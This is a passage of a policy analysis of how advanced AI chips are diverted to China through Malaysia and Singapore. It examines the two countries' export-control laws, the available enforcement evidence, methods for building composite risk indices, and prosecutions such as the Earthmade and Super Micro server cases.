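Press reports sometimes confuse billing through Singapore with shipping through Singapore. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their destinations without entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026), a news-agency account of the same remarks, reports that he acknowledged companies were transshipping chips through Singapore. An analyst who relied on the second account would probably look for the chips in port statistics.

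In customs law, transshipment requires the goods to be physically present in the country. Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) defines it as unloading items from the vehicle, ship or aircraft that brought them and loading them onto the same or another one, to be taken out of the country under a single set of transport documents. Transit is broader and includes cargo that never leaves the aircraft. Officers can in principle open such cargo, but they may have only hours to do so, and a country's import statistics often leave it out. Free zones add to the problem because traders there can store and repack goods without paying import duty and usually with less paperwork.

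In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told companies to look out for suspicious routes and transshipment points. WorldECR connects this advice with a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese buyers were getting Nvidia's Blackwell chips through third parties in Malaysia, Vietnam and Taiwan. Taiwan's inclusion shows that a country's position in trade is a weak indicator of diversion. Taiwan was one of the 18 exempt allies in January 2025, and it handles large numbers of chips for ordinary reasons because companies there assemble a large share of the world's AI servers.

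Trade with China is an even worse indicator. Malaysia traded more with China than with any other country in 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, which puts the value at RM541.9 billion, or 17.7% of all Malaysian trade. But China is also the largest trading partner of Japan and Australia, which nobody lists as diversion risks. Diversion is also too small to show up in the total. Customs officers valued the 30 servers they seized in October at RM49.5 million, less than 0.01% of that year's trade with China.

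Distance probably matters less than it might seem, because those servers were worth about $400,000 each and flying one several thousand kilometres further would cost a tiny fraction of that. Proximity may still matter if it goes with the family and business connections through which smugglers find partners. In that case, company ownership would be a better indicator than distance.

### What Malaysian law covers

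On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that "all exports, tranships and transits" of high-performance US AI chips required a permit (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The legal power that MITI used is much narrower than this announcement. But because of the announcement, Malaysia is commonly said to have controlled such chips since that date, and someone coding a yes-or-no indicator would naturally enter "yes".

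Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 contains two kinds of control. The government can put an item on its Strategic Items List, and then anyone who exports it, transships it or brings it through in transit needs a permit, whatever the buyer wants it for. For unlisted items there is section 12, a catch-all. It works in three steps:

1. The ministry tells an exporter that an item will or may serve a "restricted activity", or the exporter knows this or has reason to believe it.
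2. The exporter must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the shipment.
3. The authorities decide whether to let the shipment go, and may require a permit.

The 2010 bill defines a restricted activity as one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a transaction with people engaged in such work. This definition does not cover training a chatbot, even if the company training it is Chinese.

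MITI issued the July 2025 measure under section 12. The annex of covered chips in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) includes those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 is far above that. But the duty to notify depends on the suspected use. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur sells 1,000 H100s to a Chinese internet firm for its recommendation software. The company needs a re-export licence under US law, but under section 12 it has to notify MITI only if it has reason to suspect a connection with weapons of mass destruction.

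Two law firms read the directive this way. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* leaves open whether MITI would scrutinise exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. Wong & Partners, in W.Media's *Malaysia’s chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban on sales* (2025), adds that an exporter cannot simply plead ignorance and would need records showing that it had investigated the buyer. The ministry's own *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No 1/2025* also fits the narrow reading. Under it, officials evaluate each case and tell the applicant whether a permit is necessary, which they would not need to do if every shipment required one.

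Section 12 can arguably be read more broadly, because it applies where an item "will or may" serve a restricted activity, and "may" is a low bar. WorldECR reports that BIS has formally determined that advanced chips could enable uses in weapons of mass destruction. A Malaysian prosecutor could argue that any exporter who knew of that finding had reason to notify. According to Baker McKenzie, an exporter who applies for a permit must also attach a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated, so MITI can check compliance with US law. But MITI can't make that check when an exporter decides that section 12 doesn't apply and files no application.

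MITI described the directive as a stopgap while it considered adding the chips to the Strategic Items List, which would mean that exporting them required a permit whatever their purpose. In April 2026 MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations*, the ministry's page on the law, still gave 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive, as the date of the list's latest amendment. Baker McKenzie caution that some AI chips may already match an existing entry on the list, and so already need a permit for any purpose. India, by comparison, has put certain advanced chips, and computers that contain them, on its export-control list.

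In late 2026, Malaysian ministers pointed to the July 2025 permits, while the government admitted, according to The Rakyat Post, that it lacked specific laws to stop physical re-exports. The narrow wording of section 12 explains most of this apparent contradiction. The Vanguard USA reports that the Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could cover re-exports of chips under US restrictions.

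Johari pointed to a different gap on 12 November, when he said that if a company buys chips for its own data centres, "then I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). He was talking about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over alleged diversion to China. Wong & Partners noted in 2025 that the directive did not explicitly regulate imports or chips already installed in data centres, though they thought remote services to foreign customers might attract scrutiny under the Act.

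An index could also mislead if it scored countries by the severity of their penalties. Under the 2010 bill, a person who deliberately breaks section 12 faces at least ten years in prison or a fine of at least RM10 million, and a company faces a fine of at least RM20 million. Such an index would rate Malaysia very highly for an offence that may not cover the usual case.

### Must data centres say who their customers are?

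Malaysia does not yet require data-centre operators to report their names, locations, power use and chip imports, but the disclosure law that Johari announced in November would. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the duty would cover only chips under US export controls, and that the ministry had no details yet of operators' customers in China. Johari said it would collect customer information under the new requirements. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027, though *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law* describes the disclosure law as a separate measure.

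Even a strict disclosure duty might not reveal who uses the chips. Many Malaysian sites offer colocation, in which the operator supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. An operator may know that its tenant is a Singapore cloud company but not that the tenant has rented all its chips to a firm in Beijing. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post, makes this point and adds that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Before giving a country full marks for "mandatory disclosure", an index's compilers therefore need to check whether the duty covers the tenant's customers and the companies that own those customers. If operators report only the number of chips, a tenant could also replace missing H100s with borrowed ones before an inspection. Tom's Hardware noted that Johari had not said whether operators would have to report serial numbers.

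### What Singaporean law covers

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which governs the transfer and brokering of sensitive goods, follows multilateral arrangements, including UN Security Council controls. The US chip controls are unilateral, so Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce them, as Tan See Leng told Parliament. He also said that Singapore does not condone companies using their connection with the country to evade the US controls.

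Prosecutors therefore rely on fraud charges. US law requires server suppliers to ask who the end user will be. A Singapore company that lies to the supplier in response commits fraud under Singapore law, regardless of what the goods are or where they go. Outlook India reports that police have charged four individuals and four companies in such cases, which involve equipment from suppliers including Dell and Super Micro Computer.

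Fraud law is a reasonable substitute as long as suppliers ask the question and buyers lie in reply. It is much less useful against a reseller of second-hand chips who never asks. Investigators also need the victim's cooperation. Singapore's investigators asked Super Micro for information about transactions with Megaspeed and received very little, the minister Josephine Teo said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

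Selling 1,000 H100s to a Chinese internet firm might be lawful in both Malaysia and Singapore if the seller was honest, and a false end-user statement could lead to prison in Singapore. A simple legal checklist would miss this, because it would give Malaysia a point for its chip directive and Singapore none.

### Enforcement

Seizures and prosecutions are the easiest enforcement data to collect, but a high count can reflect either more smuggling or better detection. Malaysian customs linked the October seizure to a suspected syndicate behind five attempted shipments, including 72 servers that officers intercepted in June. This is evidence that smugglers use Kuala Lumpur airport and that its officers sometimes catch them. The number of known cases is the number of smuggled shipments multiplied by the share that the authorities detect. If one country has 100 illegal shipments a year and detects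 20%, while another has 200 and detects 5%, the first will report 20 cases and the second 10, so the country with half as much smuggling will look twice as bad. Nobody has good estimates of the detection rates. Outlook India mentions that India has no confirmed cases, but this is only weak evidence that chips aren't diverted from there.

Customs capacity also includes what officers can prove from documents. Johari said in November that he had not seen papers showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and that investigators would check shipping manifests and declarations (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). These checks can catch a company that declares its chips honestly but lacks a permit, though they will miss one that declares them as "electronic components".

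Whether a case is coded as under investigation can depend heavily on the date of coding. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal request from abroad. On 12 November he still had no plans to open an investigation. The next day MITI said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips, and denied having cleared the company. By 24 November Johari was describing verification with several agencies and referring questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

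A government's willingness to allow US inspections is a better indicator of diversion risk than the number of inspections. In a post-shipment verification, American officials visit a buyer to check that the goods are there and that their documents and use match what the buyer promised. Singapore has repeatedly offered to arrange such visits. BIS chooses where to inspect, so a high number of visits may reflect prior suspicion. BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025 with Singapore's help, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List because of the risk of diversion. Without the visit's findings, treating it as a sign of good control or of trouble would be a guess.

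A country's enforcement can look weak because it lacks information held abroad. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned of BIS's interest only around June. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that Wong, when asked whether the United States had helped enough, replied that "not all of it was forthcoming". His deputy, Gan Kim Yong, said in The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026) that Singapore needed evidence from other countries because it could not investigate there. A slow prosecution would lower Singapore's score on most enforcement indicators, even if it was slow because the evidence was in the United States.

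### Demand and alignment

The most direct measure of Chinese demand is the share of a country's computing capacity that Chinese companies rent. Industry insiders told The Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW of capacity serves the Chinese market. But Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that Western companies dominate among the country's hyperscalers, the largest cloud providers, and mostly use the capacity themselves (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

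Both statements could be true. Chinese firms may rent mainly from smaller operators, which Amir's remark doesn't cover. The estimate of one half is also a share of all data-centre capacity, including capacity used by shopping sites and social media that need no advanced chips. Settling the matter would require a list of customers, which MITI doesn't have. Until it has one, an index should enter the anonymous estimate with a wide margin of error or leave it out.

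Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times. The Vanguard USA describes the cap as applying to new business, which would exempt existing contracts. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers and stay within the cap. Those chips total about 77 million TPP, more than six times the amount at which BIS now requires a licence. Compliance with the cap is therefore not evidence that a country has little Chinese demand.

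Investment figures can be misleading because they usually record only the last country the money came from. The Straits Times reports investment in Malaysia of about RM60 billion from the United States and around RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. Some of the money from Singapore may have originated in China or the United States.

Alignment is harder to measure because governments can easily promise it. Malaysia has made several such promises. Its 2025 trade agreement with the United States has an article on alignment with US export controls, as Malaysiakini notes. On MITI's instructions, data-centre operators have been told not to host or serve the companies that Washington blacklisted. According to The Rakyat Post, the government has also directed operators with chips of five nanometres and below to follow the new BIS rules. The US also restricts Nvidia's older A100, but that instruction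 would not cover it because TSMC makes the chip on a seven-nanometre process.

Singapore has promised less than Malaysia. "We do not enforce America's export controls," Wong said on 24 November, though his government is working on a mechanism through which the United States could enforce them itself. He also said that Singapore tracks the chips within its borders and knows "exactly how they are deployed". Malaysia would score higher for stated willingness, and Singapore for knowing where its chips are. Knowing where the chips are seems more valuable for preventing diversion, if Singapore's claim is accurate. BIS could test the claim by asking to see a few hundred randomly chosen chips.

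Some proposals define alignment much more broadly. In a public comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security in May 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, recommended priority access to chips for countries that screen foreign investment, harmonise their export controls with those of the United States and protect university research. These criteria are plausibly connected to leakage. The foundation would also reward countries for supporting US foreign policy and keeping their AI markets open to American firms, but a government could do both without knowing who was importing chips into its country. The foundation also notes that smugglers have obtained servers meant for Nvidia's authorised regional customers, so there is reason to examine what happens after delivery even in a country that meets every criterion.

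## How are the indicators turned into a score and a rank?

A composite index combines several indicators into one score. Its compilers put the indicators on a common scale, decide how much each one counts, and add or multiply the results. Those choices affect the ranking, so two teams with the same data on permits, seizures and Chinese tenants could publish opposite rankings without either making a mistake.

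### The Peddling Peril Index

The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) is a close published model for a diversion score. It ranks 200 countries and territories by the quality of their controls on strategic trade, meaning trade in goods useful for weapons. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) explains the method behind the fourth edition, which uses information gathered in 2022 and 2023. The index comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that concentrates on nuclear weapons, and its indicators mostly concern nuclear trade. A country can therefore do well on the PPI without any rules about AI chips.

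The index has 104 components: 88 indicators that earn points, nine that deduct them, five opportunities for extra credit, and two rounds of expert judgement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each indicator that earns points is worth up to 5, 10 or 15, depending on whether the compilers consider its impact low, medium or high.
2. The compilers add up a country's points within each of five groups.
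3. They rescale each group to 100 and multiply it by a weight of 1, 2 or 4.
4. They add the five results, for a maximum of 1,300.

| Group | Raw points available | Weight | Final points available | Final value of one medium-impact indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International commitment (treaties and memberships) | 230 | 1 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Legislation | 130 | 2 | 200 | 15.4 |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 185 | 2 | 200 | 10.8 |
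| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 135 | 4 | 400 | 29.6 |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 215 | 4 | 400 | 18.6 |

The last column is calculated from the others. A medium-impact indicator earns 10 raw points, so in the financing group it adds 10 × 400/135 = 29.6 points to the final score. The impact labels are misleading when compared across groups, because a "low-impact" financing indicator adds 14.8 points while a "high-impact" treaty membership adds only 6.5.

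Albright and colleagues gave most weight to financing and enforcement to measure what countries do more than what their laws say. That aim is sensible, but the weight on financing would be hard to justify for AI chips. Proliferation financing means paying for weapons of mass destruction or the goods to make them, and many of the financing indicators are ratings by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. A Chinese internet company that pays a Malaysian reseller for H100s may not break any of those standards. An AI chip index that copied the PPI's weights would base almost a third of its score on indicators only loosely connected with chip diversion.

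The deductions can be large. China lost 35 raw points for its part in breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea: 20 for more than 15 documented violations, 5 for being a repeat offender and 10 because some violations were military. Weighting raised the deduction to about 65 points. Twenty-two countries had negative scores for financing, and the lowest total in the index was −188.

*The Peddling Peril Index* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the previous edition, is nearly right that no single criterion can "make or break" a country. The most valuable ordinary indicator is worth 44 points in the 2023/2024 edition. But one FATF rating, on whether a country freezes the funds of people under UN sanctions for proliferation, can add or subtract 10 raw points, so the best and worst ratings are 59 final points apart.

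Some facts also count twice. If the United States or the European Union has blacklisted companies in a country, the country can lose points under financing and miss out on points under enforcement. The compilers' blacklists include the US Entity List, so if the US Commerce Department adds the cloud company Megaspeed to it, Singapore's next PPI score could fall. Anyone who then used that score to check BIS's view of Singapore would partly be comparing the US government's opinion with itself. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2005), in its guidance on composite indicators, stresses that compilers should analyse how their indicators relate to one another before combining them, which is how one would find such overlaps.

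The rounds of expert judgement affected 13 countries under financing and about two dozen under enforcement. The compilers made the enforcement deductions in the 2019 edition and have not changed them since. They also gave Hong Kong the same score as China, despite collecting separate data for it, because they believe the two export-control systems have been effectively indistinguishable since the national security law of 2020.

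Albright and colleagues warn that a difference of up to 50 points either way in a country's score is not significant, so their published ranks look much more precise than the scores justify. For example, the country in 20th place, with 1,003 points, is within 50 points of every country from 4th to 29th.

### Comparing like with like

It would be odd to expect a small island state with no industry to have the export-control system of Germany. The PPI's compilers therefore also rank countries within three tiers:

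| Tier | Which countries | Number | Score needed to count as high-scoring | Number that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Can supply a significant part of what is needed to make weapons of mass destruction or deliver them | 56 | Two-thirds of the points (867) | 36 |
| Two | Transshipment concerns | 58 | Half (650) | 25 |
| Three | All others | 86 | Half (650) | 6 |

These tiers differ from those in the AI Diffusion Rule, where the tier was itself the assessment of a country. A country's PPI tier depends on the part it could play in illicit trade, and its score depends on how well it controls that trade.

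A chip index could borrow this idea and compare countries that make or assemble servers with each other, trading hubs with other trading hubs, and countries with large data centres with their peers. Taiwan handles far more AI servers than Brazil, so it needs a correspondingly better system to keep the same share of them from being diverted. But tiers only help compare countries within the same tier. A licensing officer with one application from Taiwan and one from Brazil still has to compare the two directly.

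### Adding scale

The PPI score measures the quality of controls but not the volume of goods that pass through them. The Financial Secrecy Index accounts for both quality and volume. The Tax Justice Network, a British campaign group, uses the index to rank 141 countries and territories by how much they help people hide money from other countries' authorities.

Each country gets a secrecy score from 0 to 100, which is a plain average of 20 indicators. It also gets a scale weight, its share of all the financial services that countries sell to foreigners. Tax Justice Network's *Financial Secrecy Index Methodology* (2025) gives the formula for combining them:

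Index value = (secrecy score)³ × ∛(share of the market)

Doubling a country's secrecy score multiplies its index value by eight, whereas doubling its market share multiplies the value by only 1.26.

The compilers used cubes and cube roots because market shares vary much more than secrecy scores. Tax Justice Network's *Why do we include a scale weight in our index?* reports that in an older edition, the secrecy scores ranged only from 38 to 80, while the market shares ranged from that of tiny St Lucia to that of the United States. If the compilers had simply multiplied the two, the ranking would have been little more than a list of financial centres by size.

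Size still matters under the formula. BVI News' *BVI ranked in top 20 countries enabling financial secrecy* (2025) reports that the Cayman Islands came 19th with a secrecy score of 73, and the United Kingdom 20th with a score of 45. To draw level, the United Kingdom would need about 78 times the Cayman Islands' share of the market, since (73/45)⁹ ≈ 78. (The ninth power comes from undoing a cube root and then cubing.)

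The same increase in market share also raises a small financial centre's index value proportionally more than a large one's. If a country's market share rises from 0.01% to 0.11%, its index value more than doubles, whereas a rise from 10% to 10.1% increases the value by about 0.3%. *The JRC Statistical Audit of the Financial Secrecy Index 2018* (Becker and Saisana, 2018) found that small financial centres therefore differ from each other mainly because of their market shares, and large ones mainly because of their secrecy scores.

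The Tax Justice Network calls its choice of formula subjective. The formula suits its aim of drawing attention to harmful laws and pushing governments to change them. But the same formula could badly mislead a customs agency that wants to know where the most chips are going missing.

### Three invented countries

A small example with invented figures shows how much the ranking depends on the formula. N is the number of advanced AI chips in a country. The weakness of its controls, w, runs from 0 (no gaps) to 1 (no controls). Demand from barred buyers, d, also runs from 0 to 1.

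| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (N) | 200,000 | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| Weakness of controls (w) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Demand from barred buyers (d) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Country A is a large data-centre market with good controls and many would-be smugglers. Country B has hardly any controls, but also few chips and little interest from smugglers. Country C is between the two on all three counts.

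| Formula | A | B | C | Riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness alone (w) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | B, C, A |
| Secrecy-type formula (w³ × ∛share of chips) | 0.007 | 0.144 | 0.076 | B, C, A |
| Risk per chip (w × d) | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.35 | C, B, A |
| Expected volume (N × w × d) | 36,000 | 540 | 21,000 | A, C, B |

The secrecy-type formula uses each country's share of the three countries' 262,000 chips, which is 0.229 for C. Multiplying the cube root of that share, 0.612, by 0.5³, or 0.125, gives C a score of 0.076. Country B comes first even though it has less than 1% of the chips. Its controls are 4.5 times as weak as A's, and cubing turns that into a factor of 91. A has 100 times as many chips as B, but the cube root reduces that to a factor of 4.6.

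Ranking by **weakness alone** suits a government that wants to help others write export laws or train customs officers. Country B needs that help most. Albright and colleagues recommend the PPI for this use. A list of missing laws is more useful to a training team than an estimate of smuggled chips.

The **secrecy-type formula** suits a campaign for legal reform whose organisers want to name the countries with the worst rules without spending all their time on places with no market. It leaves out d, so it is a poor guide to where smugglers are likely to go.

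**Risk per chip** is what a licensing officer or a seller needs when considering a single order. If the order is for 1,000 chips, it makes no difference that A already has 200,000. But the figure is a national average. If nearly all of A's chips are in data centres run by American cloud companies, a low average is weak evidence that an order from a trading company registered last month is low-risk.

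An enforcement agency can use **expected volume** to see where the most chips might be leaking. If it could send advisers to one country and halve the weakness of that country's controls, it would prevent 18,000 diversions in A, 10,500 in C or 270 in B. But if its budget only covers physical checks on 1,000 chips, it should expect to find about 350 missing in C or 180 in A, so it would do better to send its inspectors to C.

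These volumes assume that w × d is the actual share of chips that leak, which nobody has shown. If the true share were a tenth of w × d everywhere, the volumes would fall to 3,600 for A, 54 for B and 2,100 for C, and the order would stay the same. The order could change if leakage rises faster than w × d, as it might if smuggling networks only become profitable once controls are weak and demand is strong. If the share were the square of w × d, the volumes would be 6,480 for A, 146 for B and 7,350 for C, and C would come first.

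Even without that complication, A's lead depends on a fairly small difference in one estimate. If A's weakness were 0.11 instead of 0.2, its expected volume would be 19,800 and C would rank above it. An error of that size would be easy to make, because the existing indicators show little about whether customs officers catch smuggled servers.

### Putting indicators on a common scale

An index that adds its indicators has to convert them to common units first, since nobody can sensibly add 60,000 chips to a weakness of 0.5. The usual method is min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country 0, the highest 1, and the others a place in between:

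scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Country C's 60,000 chips become (60,000 − 2,000) / (200,000 − 2,000) = 0.29. The Basel AML Index, which ranks countries by money-laundering risk, uses this method with a scale from 0 to 10. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Key findings of the Basel AML Index 2025* (2025) stresses that the index measures vulnerability and does not estimate how much money criminals launder.

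Min-max scaling works badly when one country is far larger than the rest. Suppose we add a fourth country with five million chips to the example. Country A's scaled value drops from 1 to 0.04, and C's from 0.29 to 0.01, so the scaled values for A, B and C now barely differ. This would be a problem for AI chips because the United States has so many of them.

One remedy is to take logarithms first, so that each tenfold increase in chips adds the same amount to the score. With the original three countries, C's value would then be 0.74 instead of 0.29. This is reasonable if an analyst cares about orders of magnitude, but much less so for counting lost chips, because going from 20,000 to 200,000 chips puts ten times as many additional chips at risk as going from 2,000 to 20,000.

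### Adding or multiplying

The equally weighted average of the three scaled indicators from the example is 0.70 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for B. Ranking by expected volume gives the same order, but the agreement is partly luck.

When an index adds its indicators, a country can make up for a bad result on one with good results on the others. A country can earn up to 1,100 points in the PPI without any for legislation, and the top-ranked country has 1,083, so in theory a country with no export-control laws could come first. No real country would, because without those laws it would struggle to earn points for enforcement.

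Diversion requires chips, a gap in the controls and a buyer. If any of them is missing, no chips leak. Multiplying the indicators reflects this, unlike adding them. A country with the most chips, the strongest demand and perfect controls would score 0 on N × w × d, but 0.67 out of 1 on an equally weighted average, only slightly below Country A.

Multiplication compounds errors. If the estimates of w and d are both 50% too high, their product is 2.25 times the true value. A zero in any one factor also makes the whole score zero. Min-max scaling always gives the lowest country a zero, so scaling the chip counts this way before multiplying would give B a risk score of zero, even though it has 2,000 chips and almost no controls.

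### Changing the weights

When indicators are added together, their weights are usually a matter of opinion. According to the Basel Institute on Governance, an independent group of experts reviews the Basel index's weights every year. The PPI's compilers settled theirs after discussions among experts. Neither procedure can show that the weights are correct, but an analyst can find out how much they affect the scores and ranks.

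The simplest test changes one weight at a time. In the example, let the weight on weakness vary, and divide the rest equally between chips and demand (with min-max scaling for the chips):

| Weight on weakness of controls | Riskiest first |
|---|---|
| Below 46% | A, C, B |
| 46% to 53% | A, B, C |
| 53% to 60% | B, A, C |
| Above 60% | B, C, A |

Raising the weight from just under 50% to just over 60% moves a country from riskiest to safest in the ranking, and two experts could easily disagree by that much.

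A more thorough test varies all the weights together. If every possible combination of the three weights is equally likely, A comes first in about 77% of cases, B in 22% and C in 1%. A compiler could report these percentages next to the ranking, but they also depend on the scaling. If the chip counts are converted to logarithms, A comes first in 68% of cases, B in 18% and C in 14%. An analyst who varied the weights but kept the original scaling would conclude that C was almost never the riskiest country.

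For this reason, the Joint Research Centre recommends testing the whole method. The compilers repeat the calculation thousands of times, each time with different weights, a different scaling method, a different way of combining the indicators, and slightly different data. They then publish a range of ranks for each country, such as "between 3rd and 11th". If a country is in the top ten in nearly every run, a government can rely on that result more than on the country's exact rank.

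The PPI's annex lists every country's score in each of the five groups, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with other weights. A reader interested in AI chips could, for example, cut the weight on financing from 4 to 1 and see which countries change rank.

### Missing data

For many countries, some of the figures do not exist or the government keeps them secret. The PPI's compilers began with about 150 possible indicators and dropped many because they could not find enough data. They rely largely on public documents, including a UN committee's tables of each country's controls on weapons-related goods. For some enforcement indicators, a country gets no points for an empty cell in those tables and partial credit for a question mark.

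A country that publishes nothing may therefore get the same score as one that does nothing. This has the advantage of giving governments a reason to publish, but it mixes poor controls with poor paperwork and rewards countries with large ministries that answer UN questionnaires in English. The sources can also differ in strictness. Albright and colleagues found that FATF's European regional body tended to judge countries more harshly than its Caribbean and Latin American counterparts, so two countries with the same banking controls could receive different ratings.

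The Tax Justice Network fills gaps with estimates. For the 2022 edition of its index, it had official figures for financial services exports from 111 of the 141 countries and territories, though six of those figures were a year old. It estimated the other 30 from the foreign-owned assets in each place, using the relationship between those assets and financial services exports in countries that report both. An AI chip index could similarly estimate a country's chips from the power consumption of its data centres, but the difficulties with power data would also affect these estimates.

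Such estimates can be far off. When data on the Cayman Islands' exports of financial services first became available, the exports were much lower than the Tax Justice Network had estimated, and the territory's scale weight fell sharply. Readers comparing the 2020 and 2022 editions could have mistaken this revision for a collapse of the Cayman financial industry.

In the example, suppose nobody knows how strong demand from barred buyers is in Country C. This is realistic, because demand is probably the hardest of the three to measure.

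| How the analyst fills the gap in C's demand | Risk per chip in C | C's place | Expected volume in C | C's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter zero | 0 | 3rd | 0 | 3rd |
| Use the average of A and B (0.6) | 0.30 | 1st | 18,000 | 2nd |
| Assume the worst (1.0) | 0.50 | 1st | 30,000 | 2nd |

Entering zero is the worst choice here because it makes the country look safe only because the analyst lacks data. In the PPI, where high scores are good, a zero has the opposite effect. The other two methods give the same rank, though their volumes differ by 12,000 chips. When the ranks differ, the compilers should publish both results or leave the country unranked.

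### Countries near the line

Governments often need to turn scores into categories, because a buyer either needs a licence or doesn't. Suppose a government requires licences for buyers in every country with a risk per chip of 0.30 or more. Buyers in Country C need them, and buyers in Country B, at 0.27, do not. But if demand in B is 0.34 instead of 0.30, its risk per chip is 0.306 and its buyers need licences too. Demand estimates are not nearly accurate enough to distinguish 0.30 from 0.34.

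The PPI's thresholds have the same problem, and its tiers make it worse. Twelve Tier One countries scored between half and two-thirds of the points, so they missed their tier's threshold but would have passed the one in either of the other tiers. A country with 700 points that developed a nuclear industry could move from Tier Two to Tier One and drop off the list of high scorers, even if its export controls had not changed. The compilers debated the thresholds intensely and decided that passing one does not mean a country's controls are adequate.

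They also sort countries into four groups using k-means clustering. The method starts with four centre points, assigns each country to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This avoids arbitrary round-number cutoffs, but it still separates countries with practically identical scores. The lowest score in the second group (586) is only seven points above the highest in the third (579), and a 50-point difference in the index is not significant.

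A country's group also depends on how other countries scored. The lowest score in the top group rose from 779 points in the 2021 edition to 878 two years later, so a country that scored 800 both times would have dropped to the second group without getting any worse. This might be fair if the aim is to identify the weakest links, since smugglers presumably compare countries too, but it would be a strange reason to impose a new licence requirement.

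Officials can keep a cutoff but make its effect less abrupt. They could treat countries within the margin of error of the cutoff as borderline and examine them individually, or change a country's category only after it has scored on the other side in two successive editions. They could also make the consequences more gradual. If the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule had risen in steps, a small error in judging a country would have lowered its cap by a few thousand chips instead of removing its whole exemption.

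## Through which countries have chips been diverted?

Malaysia is a transit country in more known cases than any other country. The evidence for these cases ranges from guilty pleas to press reports that no authority has confirmed, which weakens this finding. Published accounts of the largest US prosecution do not include which country the main buyer was in.

### Servers bought in the United States

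On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork to send servers worth more than $300 million to China through other countries. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024, when American companies could sell these chips to Malaysia and Singapore without a licence.

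Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Earthmade paid about $7.6 million for one order of 27 servers with H100s, and that a packing list shows they went to Kuala Lumpur. The indictment alleges that a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official soon afterwards to say that all 27 had been re-exported to China. Prosecutors also say that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024.

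At the same price per server as those 27, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 H100s at eight per server. The actual number is uncertain because some of the servers contained older A100s.

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that a senior vice president, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor allegedly used a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Reuters journalists Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report that the servers allegedly went through Taiwan to countries in Southeast Asia and then to China.

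Prosecutors explicitly allege that at least $510 million worth of servers reached China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege in the indictment that the buyer diverted "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth were diverted.

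According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, the contractor has pleaded guilty to four counts and the sales manager is a fugitive. The senior vice president, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it has cooperated with the investigation. The contractor's alleged jobs included helping to fill a warehouse with thousands of non-working servers before a Commerce Department inspection, which suggests that inspections that only count machines can miss diversion.

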